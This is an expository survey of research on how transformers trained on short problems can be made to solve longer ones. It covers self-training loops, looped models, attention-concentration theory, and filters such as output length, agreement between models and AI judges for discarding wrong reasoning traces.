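| Forward addition | Answer only | 10 digits | 70 digits | 60 | Output length |
| Multiplication | Chain of thought and answer | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | 31 | Output length and agreement between five models |
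| Mazes | The path, which is the answer | 9 hops | 30 hops | 21 | Agreement between three models |

Accuracy was near-perfect at the lengths reached in reverse addition, string copying and multiplication, and above 98% in forward addition up to 70 digits.

Of the tasks in the table, only multiplication includes a separate chain of thought, but in reverse addition the answer itself is a step-by-step solution. The model writes the last digit first, as people do on paper, so each new digit depends only on two digits of the problem and a carry. Forward addition is much harder because it starts with the leading digit, which can depend on carries from every column to its right. Without a filter, the model's accuracy on forward addition collapsed after a few rounds.

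Random sums are also an easy test of addition because they rarely contain long carries. A carry passes through a column only when its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so a carry through twenty columns almost never occurs by chance. Lee and colleagues built a test set with at least 500 sums for each length of carry and gave it to models that had started with ten digits and trained themselves for ten rounds. Accuracy on reverse addition stayed nearly perfect even when a carry ran through the whole number, but accuracy on forward addition fell to 80%. The models had seen few long carries, if any, in training, so the reverse addition result is good evidence that they had learned a general method.

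For multiplication, the model writes one partial product for each digit of the second number and keeps a running total. To multiply 59,843 by 841, it writes 59,843, then 2,393,720 and the running total 2,453,563, then 47,874,400, and finally the answer, 50,327,963. It writes all of these numbers backwards. The steps matter for self-training because models trained only on final products did poorly on problems longer than their training data, so they had no usable answers to learn from.

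Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication also worked poorly. Lee and colleagues instead lengthened one number at a time, training first on 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems, then on 6-by-2 and 2-by-6, and so on. Even with this gradual schedule and a chain of thought, a model without a filter got only 13.7% of 6-by-6 problems right after seven rounds. With both filters, it was nearly perfect after the same number of rounds.

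In the mazes, the model reads a list of which points connect and must write the path from start to finish. The mazes have no loops, so only one path is right, and a wrong branch leads to a dead end. Without a filter, the training loop collapsed here too. The headline figure of 30 hops is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of points stays fixed at 30 as the path gets longer. At 9 hops, 20 of the 30 points lie off the path, but at 29 hops the path uses all of them and there are no wrong branches left to take. The model still has to write a longer path and look up each connection correctly, but it has fewer choices to make.

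A second version of the mazes avoids this problem by keeping the path at nine hops and adding three points per round. Agreement between the models kept the new training data more than 99.7% correct. The maze descriptions get longer but the solutions don't, so this version tests a different ability from writing more steps.

### Faster schedules and pretrained models

Adding one length per round is slower than necessary. Models copying strings or adding reversed numbers became reliable beyond their latest training length, by a margin that grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. An accelerated schedule adds all the lengths within that margin at once. Suppose a model trained up to length $n$ is reliable up to $1.1n$. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds at one digit per round, but 20 if each round uses the whole margin, because length then grows exponentially with the number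 of rounds. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that, for one idealized task, the length can double every round.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, acceleration cut the rounds needed for 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19, with perfect accuracy at the end. It also worked for copying and reverse addition.

To decide which lengths were safe, however, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set with correct answers. For copying and addition, a length qualified once the model got more than 99% of its test problems right, so at most about one in a hundred training examples of that length would be wrong. The correct answers were used only to choose which problems entered the training data, and were never part of it themselves. The schedule therefore partly acts as a filter, and it relies on information that would be missing in a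 subject where nobody can solve the longer problems. They acknowledge this and suggest that practical versions would need some substitute for test accuracy.

Lee and colleagues repeated reverse addition with two of Meta's Llama models, of one and three billion parameters, which had been pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. Both extended their range in fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model, and the larger Llama went furthest. Size may not be the only reason. Pretraining covers texts far longer than a hundred-digit sum, so the positions in such a sum were not new to them. They may also have seen additions during pretraining that were longer than the ten or sixteen digits in the fine-tuning data.

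### Why the control with a looped rival gained so little

Lee and colleagues' models extended their range many times over, while Yu and colleagues found only a slight gain when their standard model trained on its own traces. The two experiments differ in almost everything:

| | Yu and colleagues' control | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Arithmetic, edit distance and longest increasing subsequence, in one model | One task per model |
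| Output | Chain of thought, then a one-token answer | Mostly the answer alone |
| Position encoding | Rotary | None, except in the Llama models |
| Rounds | 5 | About 20 to 100 |
| Filter | The final answer must match | None, output length, or agreement on the whole output |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so any explanation is an inference. The filter and the size of the steps seem the most likely causes.

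In one version of the control, Yu and colleagues' filter had access to the true answers, which is more outside information than most of Lee and colleagues' models got. But it checked only the last token of a trace that could be hundreds of tokens long. In Lee and colleagues' copying and addition tasks, the answer is the whole output, so an output with a correct answer can't contain wrong steps. In multiplication it can, but at least four of five models had to write the same output, including the steps. A mistake in a partial product would normally break the agreement even if the final answer was right.

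An answer filter can fail badly on the longest increasing subsequence. The first phase of self-training used sequences of 101 numbers, which take eleven steps, but as described earlier, the model probably stopped after ten, so its trace would cover only the first 100 numbers. In a randomly shuffled sequence of this length, adding one more number changes the length of the longest increasing subsequence only about one time in ten. Most of the truncated traces would therefore have had the right answer and passed the filter, and training on them would have taught the model to leave out the eleventh step. (On sequences of 105 numbers, the model did write an eleventh step, but most of it was wrong.) A filter on output length would catch truncated traces, as long as some of the traces it compares them with are complete.

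Both experiments lengthen problems by one unit at a time, but the units differ in size. By the rough count used earlier, going from 15 operators to 16 adds 32 tokens to an arithmetic trace, while going from 16 digits to 17 adds one digit to a reversed sum. If a model got each additional token right 99% of the time, it would get all 32 right only 72% of the time. The relative difference is smaller, since the arithmetic trace grows by 13% and the sum by 6%. One remedy, suggested by Lee and colleagues' multiplication schedule, is to lengthen only part of the problem in each round. In edit distance, for instance, one could first pair a 31-character string with very short ones.

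The number of rounds explains less, because Yu and colleagues' control gained little even at the lengths it had trained on. Five rounds can't take a model as far as eighty, and in reverse addition they would only get it from 16 digits to 21. But more rounds would probably not have helped the control, because each one would have started from the faulty traces of the last. Too little training is also an unlikely explanation. Each phase made 100 passes through 100,000 examples per task, or about ten million examples of each task, compared with about 1.5 million in a round of reverse addition.

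Position encoding is the hardest factor to judge because its effect depends on the task. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) describes the length generalization of rotary encoding as poor and cites earlier work in which leaving out positional encoding did better. That would favour Lee and colleagues' small models. But *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) found mixed results when it compared seven settings of rotary encoding with no positional encoding on artificial languages defined by logical rules. Rotary encoding extended further in six of the seven settings on one language, but did worse in all seven on two others.

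Rotary encoding can also help when a model learns several tasks, as Yu and colleagues' model did. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studied models that learn to handle longer problems in one task and carry that ability over to another. Models with rotary encoding did this consistently better than models with none. It is unclear whether arithmetic, edit distance and subsequences have enough in common for this transfer, so training on all three together may have helped or hurt the control.

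The experiments give further reason to doubt that the encoding was decisive. Lee and colleagues left the rotary encoding in their Llama models unchanged, and those models improved fastest. Yu and colleagues' student model also used rotary encoding, and it learned to solve problems with 25 operators once the looped model supplied the traces. So the encoding did not prevent a standard model from learning longer solutions, and at most made it worse at writing the first ones.

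## Why can training on shorter problems yield correct reasoning on longer ones?

Training on short problems can teach a model to solve longer ones if the model can find the right inputs to each step in a longer text, and if each step follows the same rule as in a short problem, so that the model has no new kind of step to learn.

### The same rule at every length

Reverse addition meets the first condition, because each step is the same whether the numbers have five digits or fifty. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) makes this idea more precise with RASP, a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out. Some RASP programs need different transformer weights for each input length, mainly because of how they look up positions. RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, rules out most arithmetic on positions, and a program written in it works at any length.

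Transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program. According to Fan and colleagues, these tasks include counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols. Ordinary addition and parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) have no known RASP-L program, and transformers do badly on longer versions of both. Reversing the digits makes the program for addition much shorter.

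A chain of thought can turn a task without such a program into one with a simple repeated step. To find the parity of a string, a model can go through the bits one by one and write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each step then requires only its last answer and the next bit, though the model still has to locate that bit in the string.

### Finding the inputs to a step

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, analyses both conditions mathematically, using tasks in which a model tracks a changing state. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then the cups in places 2 and 3. With a letter for the ball's place at each stage, the problem reads

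$$b = \text{swap}_{12}(a), \quad c = \text{swap}_{23}(b), \quad a = 1,$$

and the model writes $b = 2$, then $c = 3$. The length of the problem is the number of moves. With five or more cups, theorists believe that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task at every length in a single pass, so the written steps are necessary.

To work out $c$, the model needs the equation that defines $c$ and the current value, $b = 2$. Attention finds these two items. The feed-forward network, the part of a transformer that processes what attention has gathered, then applies the move. That job is the same at any length, but in a longer problem attention has to find the two items among more text. In the last step of a problem with $L$ moves, it has to pick them out of $2L$ equations and answers.

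Huang and colleagues call this focus on the two relevant items "attention concentration". To see why it matters, suppose the two relevant items have a combined weight of 1 and each of $m$ irrelevant items has weight $w$. The share of attention on irrelevant items is then $mw/(1+mw)$.

| Irrelevant items | Astray if $w = 0.01$ | Astray if $w = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
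| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

Both models would look excellent on short problems, but one could handle a text about a hundred times longer than the other could.

How sharply attention concentrates depends on the task. In some tasks, exactly one move leads from any given state to any other. On a dial with six positions, for example, only a turn of three places leads from 1 to 4. Mathematicians call such moves simply transitive. If the model attends to the wrong equation in these tasks, it will usually get the wrong answer, so training keeps sharpening its attention. Huang and colleagues proved that a model trained only on problems with one and two moves can then solve problems up to a length that grows as $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

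The cups problem differs because more than one rearrangement can take the ball between the same two places. With three cups, two rearrangements take it from place 1 to place 2: swapping those two cups, or moving every cup one place along. With $n$ cups, $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ rearrangements take the ball between any two given places, which for five cups is 24 out of 120. Another equation in the problem may therefore contain a move that happens to give the right answer, which Huang and colleagues call a distractor. Attending to a distractor does no harm on that problem, so the training loss can become very small while attention is still spread out. The model then handles problems at most a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

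This explanation doesn't fully account for the experiments, which compare a dial with six positions to a ball under five cups, because the share of distractors is almost the same in both. A random turn of the dial is right one time in six, and a random rearrangement of the cups puts the ball in the right place one time in five. The proof also identifies another difference, which is that many rearrangements have the same effect on the ball. As a result, the feed-forward network comes to rely much more on the move than on the current value, which makes it harder for attention to keep the two in balance.

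The same rearrangements can belong to either kind of task, depending on what the model writes down. If it records the order of all five cups, exactly one rearrangement leads from any order to any other, so a random rearrangement has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. By this theory, a model that writes more in each step could generalize further. Testing the five cups with and without the full order written down would show how much the distractors matter.

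### How each stage doubles the length

For tasks with distractors, Huang and colleagues proved that self-training can extend the length step by step. Their procedure, a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' loop, works as follows:

1. Train the feed-forward network on problems with one move, using correct answers. Attention is fixed and gives every item equal weight.
2. Freeze the feed-forward network, and train attention on problems with two moves, again with correct answers.
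3. Double the number of moves. The model from the previous stage writes the answers, always choosing the most probable one.
4. Train attention alone on those answers until the loss falls below a set threshold, then return to step 3.

They prove in Theorem 5.1 that a model trained this way up to length $2^k$ can solve problems of length $2^{k+1}$. Its error rate per step is at most $1/\text{poly}(d)$, so it falls at least polynomially as the vocabulary size $d$ grows. Ten rounds of doubling extend the length from 1 to 1,024, which would take 1,023 rounds if each added only one move. The length is limited only by the number of variable names, since each can appear only once in a chain.

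In the proof, less than 1% of attention is stray at the end of each stage. Doubling the number of equations at most doubles that share, and at 2% the model still gets the answers right, so its answers are good enough to train on. Training then brings the share back below 1%. In the proof, the loss in steps 3 and 4 counts only the second answer in each problem, so the model trains on the same early step among more and more equations. This is enough because later steps use the same rule.

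The theorem guarantees at least a doubling in problem length, and models in the experiments went further. A small transformer trained on correct answers to dial problems with 5 moves was nearly perfect at up to 160 moves, while the same training on the five-cup task reached only a modest multiple of 5. Huang and colleagues then had the five-cup model label its own problems with 10, 20 and finally 40 moves, and trained it on each set in turn. The last model was nearly perfect at 160 moves, four times the longest problem it had trained on and 32 times the longest for which it had been given correct answers. In these tests the model wrote every step itself, whereas the theorem concerns accuracy on each step when the earlier ones are correct.

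The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions about the model, which has one layer, no position encoding, and only two trainable blocks among the 25 in its attention matrix. The result also describes what happens as the vocabulary grows without limit. Most importantly for self-training, the generated answers are almost always correct, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that trains on its own wrong answers.

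The task also makes the inputs unusually easy to find, because every intermediate result has its own name. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of the equations, the trained model still attended to the right ones, so it was matching names and ignoring positions. An arithmetic trace has no such names, so the model has to find the matching place in the previous line, which may be why Yu and colleagues' models did much worse on longer problems.

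### Why looped models extend further

A looped transformer processes only the problem, not a growing trace, which helps a great deal in arithmetic. In the cup task, leaving out the trace would remove only about half of the irrelevant items, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The other advantage is that a looped model uses the same parameters in every iteration, which favours a single rule for every step. Kohli and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". An ordinary transformer finds John Lennon in its early layers and then needs to look up his spouse in later ones, which it can't do if only the early layers store that fact. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can use the fact in the next iteration. In their experiments with made-up facts, an ordinary four-layer model never learned to combine facts it had only seen separately,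 while looped models could do so with as few as two iterations.

Fan and colleagues designed their looped models for tasks that can be solved by repeating a fixed operation enough times. For parity, each iteration shifts the string by one place and combines the next bit with the running answer. Models trained on strings of up to 20 bits were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. The models also received the original problem in every iteration, which generally improved results on longer inputs.

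They also chose the number of iterations without knowing in advance how many were needed, by running the model for longer than necessary and taking the answer from the iteration in which it was most confident. This worked well when they chose one number for all test problems of the same length. Choosing separately for each problem was less reliable on tasks where the model's output kept changing after it had reached the answer.

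In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what looped models do in each iteration. They gave the models a list of rearrangements and asked for the combined result after each rearrangement. The models solved the list from the beginning, adding a roughly constant number of entries per iteration. A model trained with $T$ iterations for a list of $n$ entries learned to solve about $n/T$ entries per iteration, which is the minimum rate needed to finish the list.

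This explains why extra iterations help. A model that solves two entries per iteration needs about 16 iterations for 32 entries, and stopping earlier leaves the end of the list unsolved. The table shows average accuracy on lists of 32 rearrangements of four objects, for models trained with about eight iterations at this length.

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
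| Accuracy | 38% | 69% | 95% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |

After the whole list is solved, further iterations damage the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many entries a model solves per iteration on short problems, then dividing the length of the new problem by that rate to get the number of iterations to run. On a model they tested at 48 entries, this worked nearly as well as trying every number of iterations and picking the best.

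Even with looping, finding inputs in a long text remains difficult. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on running parities of 32-bit strings, with one iteration per bit. Two of the four training runs failed completely at 64 bits. The other two gave entirely correct outputs for at least 96% of strings at 128 bits, but for none at 256. Earlier networks that could use only nearby positions had managed 512 bits on the same task. Zhang and colleagues think their models did worse because attention covers the whole input and becomes less reliable as the input grows.

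Learning a single step before chaining steps matters for looped models too. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so learning a single step means learning a 120-by-120 table of results. The models never learned to combine long lists under the usual schedule, which started with short lists and lengthened them, but all ten runs succeeded when the models first mastered lists of two. Huang and colleagues' procedure also starts with one-step problems.

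Sesodia and colleagues found more direct evidence of step-by-step work in the link-following models of *Inside the Loop*. They ran a model from one starting point, then replaced some of its internal vectors with those from a run on the same chain with a second starting point. When they did this late enough, the model gave the answer for the second starting point. The vectors therefore held the current position in the chain, and the remaining iterations continued from there.

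An ordinary model with 32 separate layers could also learn the task, but only with a lower learning rate or with extra training signals at intermediate layers. With only the lower learning rate, nearly all of the computation happened in its last few layers. Sharing parameters thus makes a step-by-step solution easier to find.

Reusing layers also has drawbacks in larger language models. Le and colleagues use results from a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues to compare models that all apply 24 layers in total. Compared with a model with 24 separate layers, one that used 12 layers twice was 5.0 percentage points more accurate on mathematical problems, but one that used four layers six times was 4.5 points less accurate. The 12-layer model was slightly worse than the 24-layer model at predicting ordinary text.

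### Building long answers from short ones

Joining a model's answers to short problems by a fixed rule can also produce labels for long ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues analyse when these labels are better than the model's direct answers to the long problems.

To label 1133+2244, for example, the addition model solves 11+22=33 and 33+44=77, and the rule joins the answers to give 3377. But the rule can fail even when the model solves both parts correctly. For 1160+2245, the model gets 11+22=33 and 60+45=105, which gives 33105 instead of 3405. A filter can reject such cases because the second answer has too many digits.

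Three error rates describe the examples that pass the filter:

- $\rho$ is the share of joined labels that are wrong.
- $\varepsilon$ is the share of examples in which the model got at least one part wrong.
- $\xi$ is the share in which the joined label would be wrong even if every part were right.

A label can be wrong only if a part was wrong or the rule failed, so $\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi$. Joined labels are therefore better than direct ones whenever

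$$\varepsilon + \xi < \rho_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{direct}}$ is the model's error rate when it answers the same problems in one go. If a problem has four parts and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is at most 4%. With a filter that removes every failure of the rule, joining the parts is better as long as the model gets more than 4% of the whole problems wrong.

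Better labels don't guarantee a better model. The new model's error on accepted problems, $R_{\text{new}}$, satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}} \le 2\rho + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}} + \tau$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of different functions the model could learn (which include the correct one), and $\tau$ measures how far training falls short of the best fit. The factor of 2 is there because the model may copy the wrong labels and also make mistakes on problems with correct ones. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the bound promises an improvement only if the old model's error was more than twice the error in the labels.

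The bound also covers only problems that pass the filter, which can be a small fraction of all problems. Two random two-digit numbers add up to 100 or more about half the time, so the filter for joined sums would reject about half of all random four-digit problems. With five two-digit parts, a carry can cross in four places, so only about one in sixteen problems would pass.

Whether a model can handle the rejected problems depends on the task. The addition models still solved sums with carries between the parts, perhaps because they had learned to carry within each part. The models failed when the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The strings 01111 and 11200 have runs of four and two ones, but joined they have a run of six. The rule picks the longer of the two original runs and gives four. Filtering out such strings removes the wrong labels but leaves the model with no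 correct examples of them to train on. Accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

Shin and colleagues found a similar gap when a language model with two billion parameters wrote chains of computer commands. The model had learned every command separately, but some commands were missing from the longer chains it trained on. It got 88% of test chains right when all the commands had appeared in those longer chains, 73% when one command had not, and 46% when none had.

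In grid navigation, starting with a weaker model led to much lower accuracy on larger grids. After twelve rounds, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

### When written steps help and when they hurt

Tong and colleagues found that writing a proof helped on varied logic problems but hurt on those with the deepest proofs. It also hurt when a task had few different problems of a given size. The task with the deepest proofs was a version of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. These results suggest that written steps can help with one condition while making the other harder to meet.

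A simpler task suggests why. It has $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each, and a small model has to decide whether one symbol leads to another. Training uses pairs of symbols that are close together, and the test uses pairs that are further apart. Some models answer directly, while others first list the other symbols in the second symbol's chain.

With the list, the final decision is the same for near and distant pairs because the model only has to check whether the first symbol is in it. Once these models had learned the training pairs, they were just as accurate on distant pairs, regardless of the number of chains. The accuracy of models that answered directly fell in proportion to $1/B^2$, because what they had learned about near pairs didn't carry over to distant ones.

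But a longer list makes the one relevant symbol harder to pick out. The longest chain the listing models could learn grew with the square root of their width (the number of values in each internal vector), whereas for models that answered directly it grew in proportion to the width. Doubling the chain length therefore requires a listing model four times as wide, but a model that answers directly needs to be only twice as wide.

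This theory applies to a one-layer model and doesn't account for the language models' failure to stop writing. Apart from that failure, the language models that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes than those that answered directly. The experiment doesn't show whether training on longer generated proofs would have taught the proof-writing models when to stop.

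## How are wrong traces removed when the right answers are unknown?

When nobody has solved the longer problems, a filter has to rely on indirect signs that a trace is wrong, such as an unusually short length or different answers from other models. No such sign is fully reliable, but a filter still improves the training data if it discards a larger share of the wrong traces than of the right ones.

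Suppose a share $p$ of the teacher's traces are right, and the filter keeps a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of right traces among those that remain is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If half the traces are right, and the filter keeps 80% of the right ones but only 8% of the wrong ones, then 91% of the remaining traces are right. A filter that keeps a fraction $a$ of the right traces and a fraction $b$ of the wrong ones multiplies the ratio of right traces to wrong ones by $a/b$, which here is ten.

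That factor exceeds 1 only if some check can distinguish the teacher's right traces from its wrong ones. A teacher that reviews a trace by the same faulty method that produced it will approve its own mistakes, so $a$ and $b$ are equal and the filter has no effect. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognizes them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Song and others that identifies this gap as a key limit on self-training.

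Checking a path through a maze is much easier than finding one. Finding a path means choosing a branch at each junction before knowing where it leads, but checking it only requires looking up whether each point connects to the next. For addition, checking an answer is hardly easier than computing it, because the obvious way to check a sum is to add the numbers again. A filter for addition therefore has to rely on comparing outputs with each other.

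### Discarding outputs that are too short

The filter that needs the least computation compares only the lengths of outputs. Lee and colleagues noticed that a model's wrong outputs on problems beyond its training range are often too short. In multiplication, most wrong outputs were too short, and these often left out one or more steps of the chain of thought. The filter finds the longest output in a batch and discards every output that is shorter by more than a set margin. The margin was 10 tokens in multiplication and 2 in forward addition.

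Filtering by length misses any output that has the right length but a wrong digit. Such mistakes are common in addition, where the wrong digits were most often off by one. The filter can also miss a dropped digit. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has 20 or 21 digits, so the margin has to allow a difference of one, and a 21-digit sum that has lost a digit looks like a 20-digit sum.

The filter also assumes that the longest output in the batch is complete. If every output stops a step early, all of them pass. If one output runs on far too long, the correct outputs look too short by comparison and fail. Despite these weaknesses, forward addition needed no other filter. In multiplication, the filter helped less than a vote between models, and using both worked best.

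### Keeping what separately trained models agree on

For the vote, Lee and colleagues train several models separately, have them all solve the same problems, and keep an output only if enough of the models produce exactly the same one. Multiplication required four of five models to agree, and mazes required all three. (The more common method draws several answers from one model, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. They wanted a single best output from each model, because each problem has only one correct output.)

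Voting among models filters out wrong outputs because right outputs are identical, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. Five models trained on multiplication up to 5-by-5 digits got 31% of 5-by-6 problems right on average, though their accuracy varied widely. Of the outputs that at least four models agreed on, 93.3% were right. The vote raised the odds that an output was right from 0.45 to about 14, so right outputs were about 31 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. In the training loop, the models worked up to 5-by-6 problems gradually, so their outputs were presumably more accurate before the vote.

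The drawback is that most problems produce no agreement. If the five models make their errors independently and each is right 31% of the time, the chance that at least four are right is

$$5(0.31)^4(0.69) + (0.31)^5 \approx 0.035.$$

Only about 3.5% of the problems would then yield a right answer that passes. To collect 50,000 such answers, each model would have to attempt about 1.4 million problems, which comes to 7.2 million outputs in all.

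### Easy problems and shared mistakes

In practice the errors are not independent, partly because some problems are easier for every model. More problems then pass than the calculation suggests, but most of them are easy ones. The table applies the same formula to problems of different difficulty:

| Chance that each model is right | 20% | 31% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least four of five are right | 0.7% | 3.5% | 19% | 53% | 92% |

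If each model solved half the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the easy half would supply more than 99% of the right answers that pass. The next model would then train almost entirely on problems that the previous model already solved 90% of the time.

How much this matters depends on whether the hard problems require anything the model can't learn from the easy ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the models could handle the kind of sum that the filter had removed, but not the kind of symbol string it had removed. In SECToR, Zhang and Parkes found that the final model's accuracy on 30-digit sums depended little on how many carries a sum contained or how many came in a row, which suggests that the model had learned more than the easy sums. But random sums rarely contain very long runs of carries, so the test barely covered the hardest ones.

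Shared mistakes are a more direct threat, because agreement is evidence of correctness only if the models would have made different mistakes. Suppose five models were all trained on traces of at most ten steps, and all stop after ten steps when a problem needs eleven. They may produce the same truncated trace, and neither an agreement check nor a length filter would catch it.

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of running the vote in multiplication. Five models that all trained on one shared set of generated traces did worse on longer problems than five that each trained on their own set. This is likely because all five models learn the same mistake from a wrong output in a shared set, then agree on it at the next vote. It made little difference whether the models had started from the same correct examples. Without a vote, a single model that generated five times as many traces per round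 did worse than one that generated the usual number.

### Getting a second opinion from the same model

SECToR has only one model, so it takes a vote among that model's own answers. The model guesses the answer after each of five slow steps, and the most common guess becomes the label. Zhang and Parkes call this simplify-then-guess.

A mistake in a slow step affects only the guesses that come after it. If the fourth step is wrong and the guesses are otherwise right, the first three guesses still outvote the last two. But a mistake in the third step affects three guesses, which can outvote the two good ones, and a mistake in the first step affects all five. The vote is therefore better at removing bad guesses than bad slow steps. This suits SECToR, because its direct answers were less accurate than its slow steps, which were nearly perfect.

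A second check uses the fact that $a+b$ equals $b+a$. The model runs the whole procedure in both orders, and SECToR discards the problem if the answers differ. The text of a slow step depends on which number comes first, so for slow examples Zhang and Parkes compare answers instead of text. The model takes one slow step in each order, directly adds what is left, and must reach the same total both times.

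The check misses any mistake that doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. If the model forgets the carry in 58+67, it gets 115 instead of 125, and it may well get 115 for 67+58 too.

Zhang and Parkes found extremely high error rates when the model directly answered sums one digit longer than before. Simplifying the sum step by step reduced the errors, simplify-then-guess reduced them further, and comparing the answers from both orders of the sum reduced them again. In the larger model, however, plain simplification did about as well as simplify-then-guess after the order check, and sometimes better. They speculate that plain simplification's mistakes differ more between the two orders, which would make them easier to catch. If so, a filter can work better with a less accurate source of answers when that source's mistakes are less correlated.

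These checks take a lot of computation. Each direct label requires five slow steps and five guesses in each of two orders, for a total of 20 outputs. SECToR therefore used a tenth as many examples per round in self-training as in the initial phase, when a script wrote the examples.

### Programs and AI judges

For mazes, Lee and colleagues tried a short program that checks whether every move follows an existing connection and whether the path ends at the right point. Both checks are needed because a path can follow real connections to the wrong place, or reach the goal by jumping between unconnected points. In a maze without loops, a path that passes both checks and never visits a point twice must be the right one.

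Checking the moves worked much better than checking the endpoint, probably because the endpoint is given in the problem and the model can copy it even when its path is wrong. A path of twenty hops has twenty moves that could be wrong. Agreement between three models worked about as well as the checking program. This is encouraging for tasks where nobody can write such a program, but the mazes were small enough for the models to solve most of the time.

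A language model can also judge the traces. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt about 3,000 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The same model then judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the 2,322 that passed were used to fine-tune a nine-billion-parameter student. This is distillation from a stronger model, but the filtering problem is the same because nobody had recorded the right outcomes.

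The student completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks, compared with 37.0% for a student trained on all the attempts, including those that failed the check. Chance could plausibly produce this difference of 17 tasks. The judge also depended on hints that the model had written, when it invented the tasks, about what success would look like. Without the hints, the verdict changed for 21% of the attempts. Lù and Reddy haven't measured how often the judge passes attempts that a person would reject.

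### Does a right answer make up for wrong steps?

Even checking traces against the true answers may not be enough. In a control experiment by Yu and colleagues, this led to only a slight gain. They say the gain was small because some traces had right answers but wrong steps. Other experiments, however, suggest that wrong steps do surprisingly little harm.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 traces from a reasoning model, after damaging the traces in different ways. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

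| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps has minimal impact. "Minimal" is too strong, because training on traces with wrong answers added only two-thirds of the 9.6 points that correct traces added. Some of the differences are probably noise, though, since one of the problem sets has only 30 problems. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" and "but" lowered accuracy slightly more than removing all of them.

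Replacing 70% of the digits at random is also a milder test than it sounds, because the right digit remains the most common one. Some replaced digits get their original value back, so each digit is still right 37% of the time, while any particular wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns the most probable token could therefore still learn the right digit. When all the digits are replaced, the right one is no more common than the rest, which may be why accuracy collapsed.

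A model's own mistakes are less random than noise. If a teacher model always leaves out the last step, the data contains only the wrong version, so the student never sees the right one. When Lee and colleagues added errors to training data, small mistakes and missing digits like the model's own did more harm than random numbers.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on a solver's traces did about as well when the traces were unrelated to their problems as when they were correct. On problems unlike those in training, the models trained on unrelated traces did better.

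In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested longer problems, using artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. A problem might be to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in each marsh, the number of organs in each manatee, and some irrelevant facts. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations.

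| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so traces from other problems were useless beyond the training limit. Within the training range, models trained on such traces still answered 82% of problems correctly, which Puduppully and colleagues stress, but the model trained without any traces answered 88%, because short problems hardly need written steps.

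Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no harm, even though no trace from the resulting model passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained all the names and numbers, and the steps after it were intact. So a trace can be useful without being entirely valid, but to solve longer problems, the model in this experiment needed most of the trace's steps to be readable and relevant.

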